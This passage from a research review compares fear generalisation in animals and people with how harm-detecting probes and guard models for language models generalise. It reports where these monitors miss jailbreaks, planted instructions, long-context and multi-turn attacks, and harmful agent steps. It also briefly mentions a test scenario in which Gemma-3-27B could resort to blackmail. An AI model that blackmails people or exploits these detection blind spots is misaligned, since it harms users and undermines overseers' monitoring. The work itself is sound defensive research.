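| Source of the odour | Relation to the moon wrasse | Recent diet | Response of trained damselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon wrasse | Same species | Fish | Strong |
| Six-bar wrasse | Same genus | Fish | About as strong |
| Blunt-headed wrasse | Same genus | Squid | None |
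| Variegated wrasse | Same family | Fish | Weaker |
| Tail-spot wrasse | Same family | Squid | None |
| Brown dottyback | Distant | Fish | None |

The diets of the unfamiliar species could explain why the damselfish seemed to tell predators from harmless ones, so the researchers varied those diets in a second experiment with 119 fish. Trained damselfish feared both the six-bar wrasse and the harmless blunt-headed wrasse when these had eaten fish, but neither when they had eaten squid.

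A third experiment, with 181 fish, showed that a fish diet alone doesn't alarm damselfish. Damselfish that had learned to fear a squid-fed moon wrasse also feared a blunt-headed wrasse that had eaten squid, but not a six-bar wrasse that had eaten fish. They feared a new species only if it was closely related to the known predator and had the same diet.

A simple sum with a threshold could produce this pattern. An odour would score 2 points if it came from the same genus as the moon wrasse, or 1 point if it came only from the same family, plus 2 points for a matching diet. The six-bar wrasse on the matching diet would score 4 and the variegated wrasse 3, so both would pass a threshold of 2.5 and trigger alarm. A same-genus wrasse on a different diet and the distantly related dottyback on the matching diet would each score 2, too low to trigger alarm.

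Diet is a useful clue to danger on a reef, but in the second and third experiments it led the damselfish to fear a harmless wrasse and ignore a dangerous one.

Prey also miss threats that seem obvious to people. Mitchell and colleagues recount that black-tailed deer, whose natural predator is the puma, responded to a model tiger but not to a model leopard, perhaps because the leopard's spots disguised its shape. In *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment*, wood frog tadpoles that learned to fear the odour of either young or adult diving beetles also feared the odour of the other form. Tadpoles trained on tiger salamanders did not generalise in this way, probably because the salamander's odour changes so much as it grows up.

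Some animals can respond to a new threat even if it resembles nothing they have learned to fear, but a linear probe has no comparable response to novelty. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* reports that zebrafish repeatedly exposed to alarm chemicals became frightened by an unfamiliar predator's odour. Zebrafish from a low-risk background reacted to it no more than to plain water. In dangerous surroundings, novelty may be a reason for caution, although an animal that fears everything new will also avoid harmless things.

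### Detection dogs and chemical families

Trainers of detection dogs want to know which untrained odours a dog will report. Chemists can classify some odours by the length of the molecule's carbon chain or by its functional group, the cluster of atoms that largely determines how the molecule reacts. In one experiment that Caldicott and colleagues review, dogs learned an odour and then smelled mixtures containing related molecules with the same functional group. The dogs responded less as the new molecule's carbon chain got longer, much as pigeons respond less to colours further from the one they were trained on.

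A second team found only a tendency in this direction, and the odours the dogs accepted weren't consistent. Training on more odours from the same chemical family narrowed the dogs' responses, while a second training odour helped them generalize across different functional groups. Chemical categories therefore predict only roughly which odours a dog will treat as the same.

Mixtures are also hard to recognise. Caldicott and colleagues give an example in which one substance activates smell receptors A, B and C and another activates B, C and D. Together they activate all four, so the mixture might smell like either substance, both, or something else that activates the same four. A dog can also miss a familiar substance if the amount is very different from that used in training.

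Training can change which odours seem alike. When mice got the same reward for several different odours, the signals those odours produced in their olfactory bulbs became more similar. The change reversed when the experimenters rewarded the odours differently. So the similarity that guides generalization depends partly on earlier learning, and an experimenter can't always predict it from the chemicals alone.

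### Fear of a whole category

People's fear can spread through categories they already know. Dunsmoor (2011) showed volunteers pictures of animals and tools, and sometimes gave them a shock with pictures from one category. *Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog* (Zaman, Wester and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several experiments in which fear spread to other members of the category paired with shocks.

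These results could still depend on appearance, because most animals have eyes and legs and most tools don't. *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* avoids this problem by using arbitrary figures that had nothing in common except what participants learned about them. Participants first learned which figures belonged together in two groups of four. When a shock then followed a figure from one group, they also came to fear others in that group.

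This sets people apart from the damselfish, whose responses can be explained by shared odours. It also lets people recognise a new hazard that looks unlike any earlier one. Someone who knows that both burglary and identity theft are crimes can connect them without finding any resemblance between a broken window and a stolen password.

How far fear spreads within a category may depend on how typical the examples are. In *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized*, Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014) reported that fear spread more readily from typical members, such as sparrows among birds, to unusual ones, such as penguins, than the other way round. This matches how people reason about categories. They tend to assume that other birds share a property of sparrows, but they generalize less from penguins.

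The evidence for this was thin. Dunsmoor and Murphy tested 37 people and found the difference in how much they sweated but not in how strongly they said they expected a shock. Zaman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 74 people. One group got shocks with three typical birds or mammals and the other with three unusual ones, and both then saw new members of the same category. Participants expected a shock more from these new animals than from new members of the safe category, but the two groups didn't differ detectably.

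This failure to replicate is inconclusive. The statistical evidence that the groups expected shocks equally was weak. Neither group clearly sweated more in response to new animals from the danger category than to new ones from the safe category, so there was little generalization for typicality to affect. But Kesim, Pittig and Wong found the opposite pattern in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, which measured precautions instead of fear: people generalized more widely after training with unusual examples. So people extend an expected danger to new members of a category, but it's doubtful that typical examples make them extend it further.

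Fear can also spread beyond the category that the examples suggest. In *We have nothing to fear but everything*, one group got shocks with pictures of bananas and another with pictures of various fruits. Neither group got shocks with vegetables, but the fruit group sweated more at new vegetables than the banana group did. If people chose the narrowest category that fitted the examples, the fruit group should have feared only fruit.

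### Leaving out a category of attack

For a language-model probe, the equivalent test is to remove every example of one category from training. Fomin did this with the same data used for the held-out-dataset test. The table compares the accuracy of probes for Llama-3.1-8B when only the tested dataset was missing from training with their accuracy when its whole category was missing:

| Category | Only the tested dataset missing | Whole category missing |
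|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions planted in emails, tool output and other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless inputs | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on plain harmful requests probably fell so sharply because the category's only two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, are so similar. Accuracy fell little in the other categories, and more training examples from the same category don't always help. For one collection of planted instructions, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when the other two collections were also left out of training.

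Leaving out the two datasets labelled "jailbreak" probably didn't remove all jailbreaks from the training data, because two of the mixed datasets that Fomin groups separately also contain them. The probe's apparent success on jailbreaks could therefore come from training on these other examples.

These results have a more basic weakness as a test of new hazards, because Fomin's categories mainly describe how an attack reaches the model rather than what harm it would cause. A plain request for help making a poison and a role-play with the same aim belong to different categories. The probe that caught 44.6% of plain harmful requests was trained on jailbreaks about some of the same harms, so the figure is a generous estimate for an entirely new harm. However, the format of the requests was also new to the probe, which may have lowered the figure. A cleaner test would remove all requests about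 one harm, such as fraud, from the training data while keeping the format and source of the remaining data the same.

### Harms outside a guard model's remit

Detectors built for a narrow purpose can miss other harms completely. Fomin tested ProtectAI's guard model, which is built to detect prompt injections (instructions meant to take control of a model). It caught every attempt to extract hidden information and 73.6% of jailbreaks. It caught none of the plain harmful requests, though it wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs.

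A plain request for help with a crime contains no injection, so an injection detector that fails to flag such a request isn't malfunctioning. But an operator who relied on the detector to catch harm in general would get almost no protection from these requests.

A similar detector from the company Deepset flagged 99.8% of the plain harmful requests, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Its high detection rate is therefore little evidence that it recognised harm.

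Guard models that read written instructions have another option, because an operator can describe the missing category. Fomin tested this idea by asking Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge about 10,000 inputs, including instructions planted in other material. The table shows the effect of changing the judge's instructions:

| Instructions to the judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
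| Name the planted-instruction attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Give three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tell the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack more than doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold can't do both, so the description must have helped the model separate attacks from harmless inputs. The model still missed about three-quarters of the attacks.

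With the security-analyst instruction, the model caught far more attacks, but it treated the whole setting as a sign of an attack. It flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from one of the collections. A probe caught 68.2% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, although it had the advantage of training on many other attacks.

Describing a hazard in words can therefore help, at least for this 8-billion-parameter model, but only if someone has anticipated the hazard. Otherwise, the detector depends on whatever the model's activations for different harms have in common.

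### One direction of harm, or several?

If language models have a single general representation of harm, mean-difference probes trained separately on violence, fraud and privacy violations should all yield roughly the same direction. If models have several related representations, the directions should partly overlap, more for some pairs of harms than for others.

Suppose that each kind of harm moves the activations 2 units along a shared direction and 2 units along its own direction, which is at right angles to all the others. Suppose also that scores within each class vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on violence learns both the shared direction and the one for violence, but only the shared direction helps it detect fraud.

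Training on several harms improves matters, because averaging the examples keeps the shared part at full strength while diluting the parts that belong to only one harm. The table shows the resulting AUROC for a kind of harm missing from training. The first row, where the harm was in training, is for comparison. The other two columns assume that each harm moves the activations equally far in total, either entirely along one general direction or entirely along its own:

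| Harms in the probe's training | One general direction | Related directions | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested harm | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One other harm | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Four other harms | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A very large number of other harms | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

If all harms share one general direction, it makes no difference which harm is missing from a probe's training. If they have separate but related directions, a probe can do well on a missing harm, but never quite as well as if it had been trained on examples of it. In a real model, the overlap would vary from pair to pair, so a probe trained on violence might detect weapons requests easily and privacy violations poorly.

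### Seven kinds of harm in OLMo

The developers of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, published copies saved throughout training, so researchers can track how these directions form. Researchers took 1,000 requests for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violation. For each kind, they found the mean-difference direction, using Alpaca requests as the harmless examples. They repeated this on 39 saved copies of the model and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

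The seven directions never merged. Those for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime, and non-violent crime stayed fairly close together, those for hate speech and discrimination were further away, and the one for privacy violation was the clearest outlier. Most of this arrangement formed early in training and then stayed stable. When the developers later trained the model to follow instructions, the privacy violation and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction but remained distinct.

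This pattern fits several related representations better than a single general one. But some of the overlap may have nothing to do with harm. All the harmful requests came from BeaverTails and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, so any difference in writing style between the two collections would affect all seven directions.

For example, suppose the first of three activations measures this difference in style, the second responds to violence, and the third responds to fraud. If the direction for violence is (3, 1, 0) and the direction for fraud is (3, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.9. The directions look almost identical even though the model represents the two harms separately.

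The comparison with a general harm direction has a similar weakness, because that direction combines the same kinds of harm. Even seven mutually orthogonal directions of equal length would each have a cosine similarity of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with their average.

Directions taken from the untrained OLMo network already separated harmful BeaverTails requests from Alpaca requests very well. An untrained network can't understand harm, but different words still produce different activations. When a language model reworded the test requests, AUROC for some kinds of harm fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 on copies saved early in training. For violence and privacy violation, AUROC stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewording must have left other clues.

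A better test used harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, along with Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites of them. The untrained network scored near chance on these, and AUROC rose as training progressed. Each direction came from a single kind of harm and the test collections mix many kinds, so these results suggest the directions share something the model learned about harm.

The AUROC result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites. AUROC measures only how scores rank, so both versions could still score above a probe's threshold.

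### Harms that fit a general direction poorly

Less explicit harms provide further evidence against a single direction. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) find one general harm direction at each layer of a model, then track how an input's score along it changes from layer to layer. The score typically passes a set level at around layer 7 for jailbreaks, but only at around layer 19 for social stereotypes. It rises at 83% of the steps between layers for jailbreaks and 58% for stereotypes.

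Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their detector on a broad collection of harmful and harmless requests, but it performed unevenly on other collections. With Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 was 97.6 on HarmBench, 69.5 on a moderation test from OpenAI and 64.9 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They suggest that the last two collections contain more implicit harms, whose meaning depends on context, and that a direction learned from explicit harms doesn't fit them well.

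Part of the probe's drop has another cause, because the best guard model tested also fell, from 98.1 on HarmBench to 81.5 and 78.9 on the other two collections. Those collections are probably harder for any detector or define harm differently, which could explain more than half of the probe's drop.

In a control experiment, Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the detector's learned directions with random ones, and average F1 fell from 86.3 to 77.2. The learned directions helped, but the detector still did fairly well without them. Good performance on several collections is therefore not enough to show that a model represents harm in general.

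### A test that could decide

The evidence favours several related representations that partly overlap. A single representation doesn't easily explain why privacy violation stays separate from violence in OLMo, or why stereotypes follow a different pattern across the layers. But directions learned from one kind of harm also rank mixed harmful requests above harmless rewrites, which completely separate representations don't explain. The size of the overlap is much less certain, because drawing harmful and harmless examples from different collections can make unrelated harms look alike.

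Schwarz's matched pairs would remove most of this problem. Researchers could train a probe on pairs from one of the ten categories, then test it on the other nine and on new pairs from the same category. Repeating this for every category would give 90 results for untrained categories and ten for trained ones.

If models have one general representation of harm, all 100 results should be about equally good, apart from chance and differences in difficulty. If they have several related representations, the results should cluster, with good transfer among similar harms and poor transfer to outliers. Training on nine categories and testing on the tenth would show how much worse a broad detector performs on a kind of harm missing from its training. The researchers should report each category separately, because an average of 0.90 could include one category at 0.55, where the detector would offer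 almost no protection.

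## Does a detector still work when known harms appear in new settings?

A detector that catches a harmful request presented alone may miss the same request inside a long document, late in a conversation or among the steps of a larger task. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals, whose response to a signal can depend on where they encounter it.

### Fear that comes back in another chamber

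After an animal has learned to fear a signal paired with a shock, an experimenter can make the fear fade by repeatedly presenting the signal without the shock. Psychologists call this extinction. A change of surroundings can then bring the fear back, an effect called renewal.

*Experimental Renewal in Human Participants* (Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues) describes a classic 1983 experiment by Bouton and King. Rats learned in one chamber that a tone came before a shock. One group then had extinction, in which the tone played without the shock, in the same chamber. A second group had extinction in a different but equally familiar chamber, and a third had none. The first two groups were equally afraid of the tone throughout extinction, so the learned fear had carried over to the new chamber intact. When all the rats heard the tone in the original chamber again, the first group showed little fear,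 but on the first trial the second group was as frightened as the rats that had never had extinction.

The original chamber might have been frightening in itself, because the rats had been shocked there. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, avoided this problem by using one chamber for both the shocks and the extinction. Their 16 rats pressed a lever for food in two chambers with different walls, floors and smells (vinegar in one, Vicks VapoRub in the other). In the first chamber, the rats had 12 one-minute periods of darkness that ended in a shock, then 32 that didn't. The rats spent just as long in the second chamber, without darkness or shocks.

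Bouton and Ricker used the same ratio as Kamin, where 0.50 means no fear and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. The average was 0.15 on the last trial with a shock and 0.45 on the last day of extinction. Bouton and Ricker then tested the rats with periods of darkness in both chambers. The rats pressed significantly less in the second chamber, although they had never received a shock there (F(1,14) = 26.66). The fear returned most clearly on the first test trial.

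An experiment with four mice gives an idea of how large renewal can be. *Central amygdala micro-circuits mediate fear extinction* reports that the mice froze 32.5% of the time during the signal in the extinction chamber, and 73.0% in the chamber where they had learned the fear. They also froze more in the learning chamber before the signal began (34.8% against 21.4%), so the chamber itself accounts for some of the difference.

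Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the original fear in place and adds a second association that suppresses it. The second association is active only when both the signal and the extinction setting are present. If the fear has a strength of 1 and the suppression a strength of 0.9, the response to the signal is 0.1 in the extinction setting and 1 everywhere else.

On this account, learned safety depends more on its setting than learned danger does. But the rats learned about the danger first and the safety second, so the order may explain the difference instead. Nelson and colleagues cite later experiments in which a signal's link to an outcome also came to depend on its setting when animals learned that link second.

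Renewal has limits too. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* describes rats that learned and extinguished a response to a reward signal in one chamber, then responded less in a second chamber, the opposite of what Bouton and Ricker found. Learned fear doesn't always carry over completely either. In Nelson and colleagues' video game, some players' learned response to a warning signal weakened when the game moved to a different galaxy. A very small change may have no effect. Gao and colleagues found no difference in how fear generalized when they changed the background behind their circles from black to grey after training.

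In tests on long inputs, some probes raised false alarms and others missed nearly every attack. There is little reason to expect mainly false alarms from a probe in a new setting, because it usually learns from harmful and safe examples together. In Bouton's rats, by contrast, learned danger carried over to new settings better than learned safety.

### One harmful request in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers put harmful requests at the start, at the end or near the end of large collections of code. Harmless inputs built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

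The table shows the results for several probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers asked it to judge the inputs itself:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
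| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe fails because the surrounding code dilutes the harmful request. Suppose each of the request's 50 tokens scores 8, every other token scores −2, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. With 50 other tokens in the input, the average is 3, so the probe catches the request. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.9994, compared with −2 if the request were absent. A lower threshold can't help, because the average would vary between ordinary pieces of code by far more than 0.0006.

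An attention probe also averages, but it learns to weight some tokens more than others. Suppose it gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short input, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight and the score is 7.9. In the long one, they have about 0.6% of the weight and the score is −1.94. They would need about 4,500 times the weight of ordinary tokens to bring the score up to 0, and nothing in the short training inputs required such a large difference.

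Among the designs in the table trained only on short inputs, the most successful takes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score for the whole input. In the example, a window entirely inside the harmful request averages 8, however much code surrounds the request. Kramár and colleagues reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3.0% with this design.

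### Why taking the maximum can cause false alarms

A long harmless input gives a probe many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A probe that uses the highest token score would flag about 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens, but 59% of those with 900,000. An operator who chose the threshold using short inputs, as Kramár and colleagues did, would not see the higher error rate on long ones.

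Averaging over a window removes some of these mistakes. If one stray token scores 12 and its nine neighbours each score −2, the plain average of all ten is −0.6, which is below the threshold. A probe that uses only the highest token score would give the input a score of 12.

The running average in the table offers less protection. At each token, it adds half of the new score to half of the previous average, so the stray token raises it to ½ × 12 + ½ × (−2) = 5. This may explain why the probe that uses it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless inputs, compared with 1.2% for the probe with ten-token windows. The windows don't protect completely either, because the probe weights the tokens in each window and could give most of the weight to the stray one.

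The training method also affects error rates. The researchers used weighted averages to train the attention probe that flagged 44.0% of harmless inputs, and switched to maximum scores only for testing. They trained another probe with ten-token windows before making the same switch. That probe missed 1.7% of long attacks and flagged only 1.9% of long harmless inputs, but its results varied more between training runs.

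Training on long inputs is another solution. It cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the activations contained the necessary information even though the original probe missed it. But the training took 22 times the resources, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and the system has to keep moving them in and out. The ten-token windows achieved nearly the same result on long inputs without these extra resources.

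### Harm that develops over a conversation

Kramár and colleagues tested long conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and gradually became malicious. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26% of these attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The averaging linear probe missed 63%.

Training on long inputs helped the attention probe much less here, reducing its miss rate only from 36% to 29%, so length can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the probes' training data contained only 41 conversations that became malicious, compared with 1,928 short attacks. The last message in such a conversation may also look innocent without the earlier ones, in which case no window of ten tokens contains clear evidence of harm. The language model's activations can carry information forward from earlier messages, but training mostly on single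 requests does little to teach a probe to use it.

Some probes caught nearly all of these attacks but raised many false alarms. The linear probe with a running average missed only 5% of the attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. This is closer to the pattern expected from renewal, since the detector still responded to danger in the new setting but no longer reliably recognised harmless conversations as safe.

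Small differences between the false-alarm rates mean little, because the test seems to have contained only 61 harmless conversations (all the rates are close to multiples of 1/61). The attention probe flagged 3.3% of them and the probe with ten-token windows flagged 11.5%, a difference of five conversations.

### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

An operator can use a probe to make the easy decisions and pass the rest to a language model. This arrangement, called a cascade, needs two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one go through, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and the language model judges those in between.

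Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in cascades. The best cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone and used Flash on fewer than 10% of inputs. They estimate that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

The two detectors make different mistakes, which probably explains the gain. Flash missed fewer of the malicious conversations than the probe with ten-token windows (14% against 26%), but the probe missed fewer of the long attacks (3.0% against 6.1%). Neither reliably caught requests that another language model had disguised. The probe missed 42% of those and Flash missed 21%.

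The language model can correct a mistake only if the probe passes the case on. With the averaging probe in the earlier example, a long attack scores almost exactly the same as harmless code, so it would fall below the lower threshold and never reach the language model. A cascade therefore needs a probe that gives unfamiliar attacks at least an intermediate score.

### When the whole conversation matters

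In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences. These include harmful requests, but also legitimate ones, such as a patient asking for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in various languages, lengths and styles. The researchers then tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and tasks that used software tools.

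The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on this new data. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best one detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users.

These results may somewhat overstate the probes' performance. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found good agreement, but they also removed ambiguous cases, which are likely to be the hardest.

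Here, probes that combined information from every token did best, and those that used only the highest-scoring token or window generally did worse. The reverse was true for cyberattacks hidden in code. A single window can contain all the evidence for a harmful request buried in a document, but judging whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on text outside any one window. The best way to combine token scores therefore depends on whether the harm is concentrated in one place or spread throughout the text, and an operator has to know which is likely.

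McKenzie and colleagues found that even when a probe combines all the tokens in a very short text, harmless content can still lower the score of a dangerous request. In one of their examples, a user asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. A single word could also raise the score of a harmless message. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency".

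McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade that sent a language model the cases with probe scores closest to the median. For most of the language models they tried, the cascade worked better than either detector alone. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is plainly safe. The same rule would send mostly safe requests to the language model and leave the doubtful ones to the probe. An operator would instead need to send the language model the cases that score near the alarm threshold.

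### Harm spread over an agent's steps

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by editing files and running programs. The steps in its task may each look ordinary but do harm together. Reading a list of customers is normal, and so is uploading a file to an outside server, but doing both could leak private data.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, collected 2,653 tasks of this kind. They gave guard models the instructions for the first step, then the first two steps together, and so on. The table shows how many tasks each guard model flagged:

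| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The low rates for the first step aren't necessarily failures, because that step may be harmless by itself. The last column is more worrying, because the best guard model missed 73% of the tasks even with every instruction available. A larger model didn't help, since the three sizes of Qwen3Guard performed almost equally well. Feng and colleagues suggest that the problem is the guard models' training data rather than their size.

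Llama Guard flagged 35% of tasks after reading four steps and 27% after reading all the steps. The first figure covers only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, while the second also includes all the shorter ones, so the drop doesn't mean that later steps made tasks look safer.

It's unclear how much of the rise from one step to the next came from recognising harm. A longer text gives a guard model more chances to react to an alarming word, just as a million tokens give a probe more chances to make a mistake. False-alarm rates for harmless tasks of the same length would show how much of the rise came from length alone, but Feng and colleagues don't report them.

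The guard models also read only the instructions, not the agent's actions. In a separate test, a language model that read the actions and was given the harmful goal judged 23% to 34% of runs harmful after the first step. These runs used one language model in three agent systems. The actions may therefore reveal harm earlier than the instructions do, but this judge had the advantage of being given the goal, which no guard model would have in practice.

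### Can a probe tell what an agent will do next?

Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether a probe could detect a harmful action before an agent took it, which would make the action easier to stop. They found no reliable early warning in the three language models they tested (*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, ICML workshop paper, 2026).

The researchers took activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the end of an unsafe passage that the model was about to continue or abandon. A probe could identify the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe on one subject and tested it on another, it gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

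The second test used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a further-trained version of it. A direction in the activations separated the two versions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when the direction was used as an alarm for unsafe behaviour, its score did not cross the threshold in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe passage. The direction had captured a difference between the two models, which need not be related to what either was about to do.

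In the third test, Fomin and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a scenario in which it could resort to blackmail, and added directions representing emotions to its activations. This could change the model's behaviour, but so could adding directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and the weather. The test was therefore weak evidence of a specific link between the emotions and blackmail.

They also compared two versions of the scenario that began with the same text. The activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as expected, because a language model computes the same activations for the same text, apart from small numerical errors. If the information that leads to blackmail arrives only later, a probe cannot find it in the earlier activations. The probe can at most estimate how often similar situations end in harm.

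## What kinds of training make a detector generalize further?

Reweighting the same examples barely changed Fomin's probes, while adding matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests greatly improved Schwarz's. The pairs included requests about dangerous topics with no harmful aim, which the original examples lacked. Other remedies also add something new, such as training to detect a difference or a written description of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

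### Practice in telling things apart

Some therapists teach people with post-traumatic stress disorder to notice how a harmless trigger differs from the original danger. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* (Lommen, Duta and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who had survived a head-on crash at night. Bright lights against a dark background brought the memories back. In therapy he looked at various such lights and concentrated on how each differed from the headlights.

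Lommen and colleagues tried a laboratory version with 80 healthy volunteers, most of them students in Oxford. A randomly chosen half practised telling figures apart. In each of 30 trials, they saw two figures in quick succession and judged whether they differed in shape, in colour or not at all, and a sound indicated whether they were right. The other half saw the figures one at a time and picked a word related to each, such as "milk".

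Everyone then learned about ten triangles that ranged from white to black. A shock followed the two triangles at one end of the range but never the two at the other end. In the test, participants could press a key to avoid a possible shock from the two safe triangles and the six in between. No shock followed these eight triangles, so every press was unnecessary.

Both groups pressed more often the closer a triangle was to the danger signals, but in the discrimination group pressing stayed low for longer before it rose. According to the fitted model, a typical participant would avoid a triangle in the middle of this range about 50% of the time after the control task and 21% of the time after discrimination practice. The size of that gap is very uncertain, since its standard error is three-quarters of the estimate. The statistical evidence is the difference in shape between the two curves,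 which only just reached significance.

The groups expected shocks equally often, so the practice may have made people more willing to take a risk they still perceived. That would change their threshold rather than steepen the gradient. In an earlier experiment that Lommen and colleagues describe, by contrast, discrimination practice narrowed people's ratings of risk but not their startle reflex.

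Lommen and colleagues don't firmly conclude that the practice reduced avoidance, because they hadn't measured avoidance beforehand. Random assignment makes an existing difference between the groups unlikely but can't rule it out, especially as only 66 people remained in the final analysis. The practice also used the same shades as the test, so it may have helped people with those shades without making them more discriminating in general.

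The practice involved no shocks, so it didn't teach people which shades were dangerous. If it worked, it probably changed how people saw the shades or how they acted on what they saw. Ordinary probe training can't change the probe's input, because it adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the language model's activations as they are. But a developer can change the activations by giving the language model additional text.

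### Asking the model to classify

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the question. They call this method prompted probing. They tested it on a version of GPT-4o with two distribution shifts, one from English to other languages and one between single messages and conversations. At the same level of performance on familiar data, the prompted probe did at least as well as an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons.

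In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) investigated which part of the added text matters, using 13 datasets and three language models and testing on held-out datasets. They appended a short instruction to each request and applied the probe at the instruction's last token. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't change the answer the user gets.

One version told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". Another offered the classes "A" and "B" without saying what they meant. The table shows how much each version changed AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding nothing:

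| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The letters worked about as well as the meaningful names, even though they don't indicate what to detect. They can work because the probe still learns from labelled examples which activations go with harm. The improved ranking therefore doesn't depend on the word "malicious" or on the model answering a question about malice.

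David and Fomin offer two explanations. Preparing to classify an input might make many kinds of differences between inputs easier to read. Or a request to classify might prompt the model to sort inputs by safety, because its training made that distinction so important. Testing the A/B instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as task type, would help decide between them. Neither explanation requires the probe to have learned what harm is, and David and Fomin don't claim that it has.

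The evidence that classification itself causes the improvement is also weaker than the Llama results suggest. On Gemma, even the fact about the ocean helped. When David and Fomin used probes that combine all the tokens, that fact raised AUROC on Llama by an average of 1.5 points across four designs, compared with 2.0 for the letters. Some of the benefit may come from the extra tokens themselves, which the model processes after it has read the whole request.

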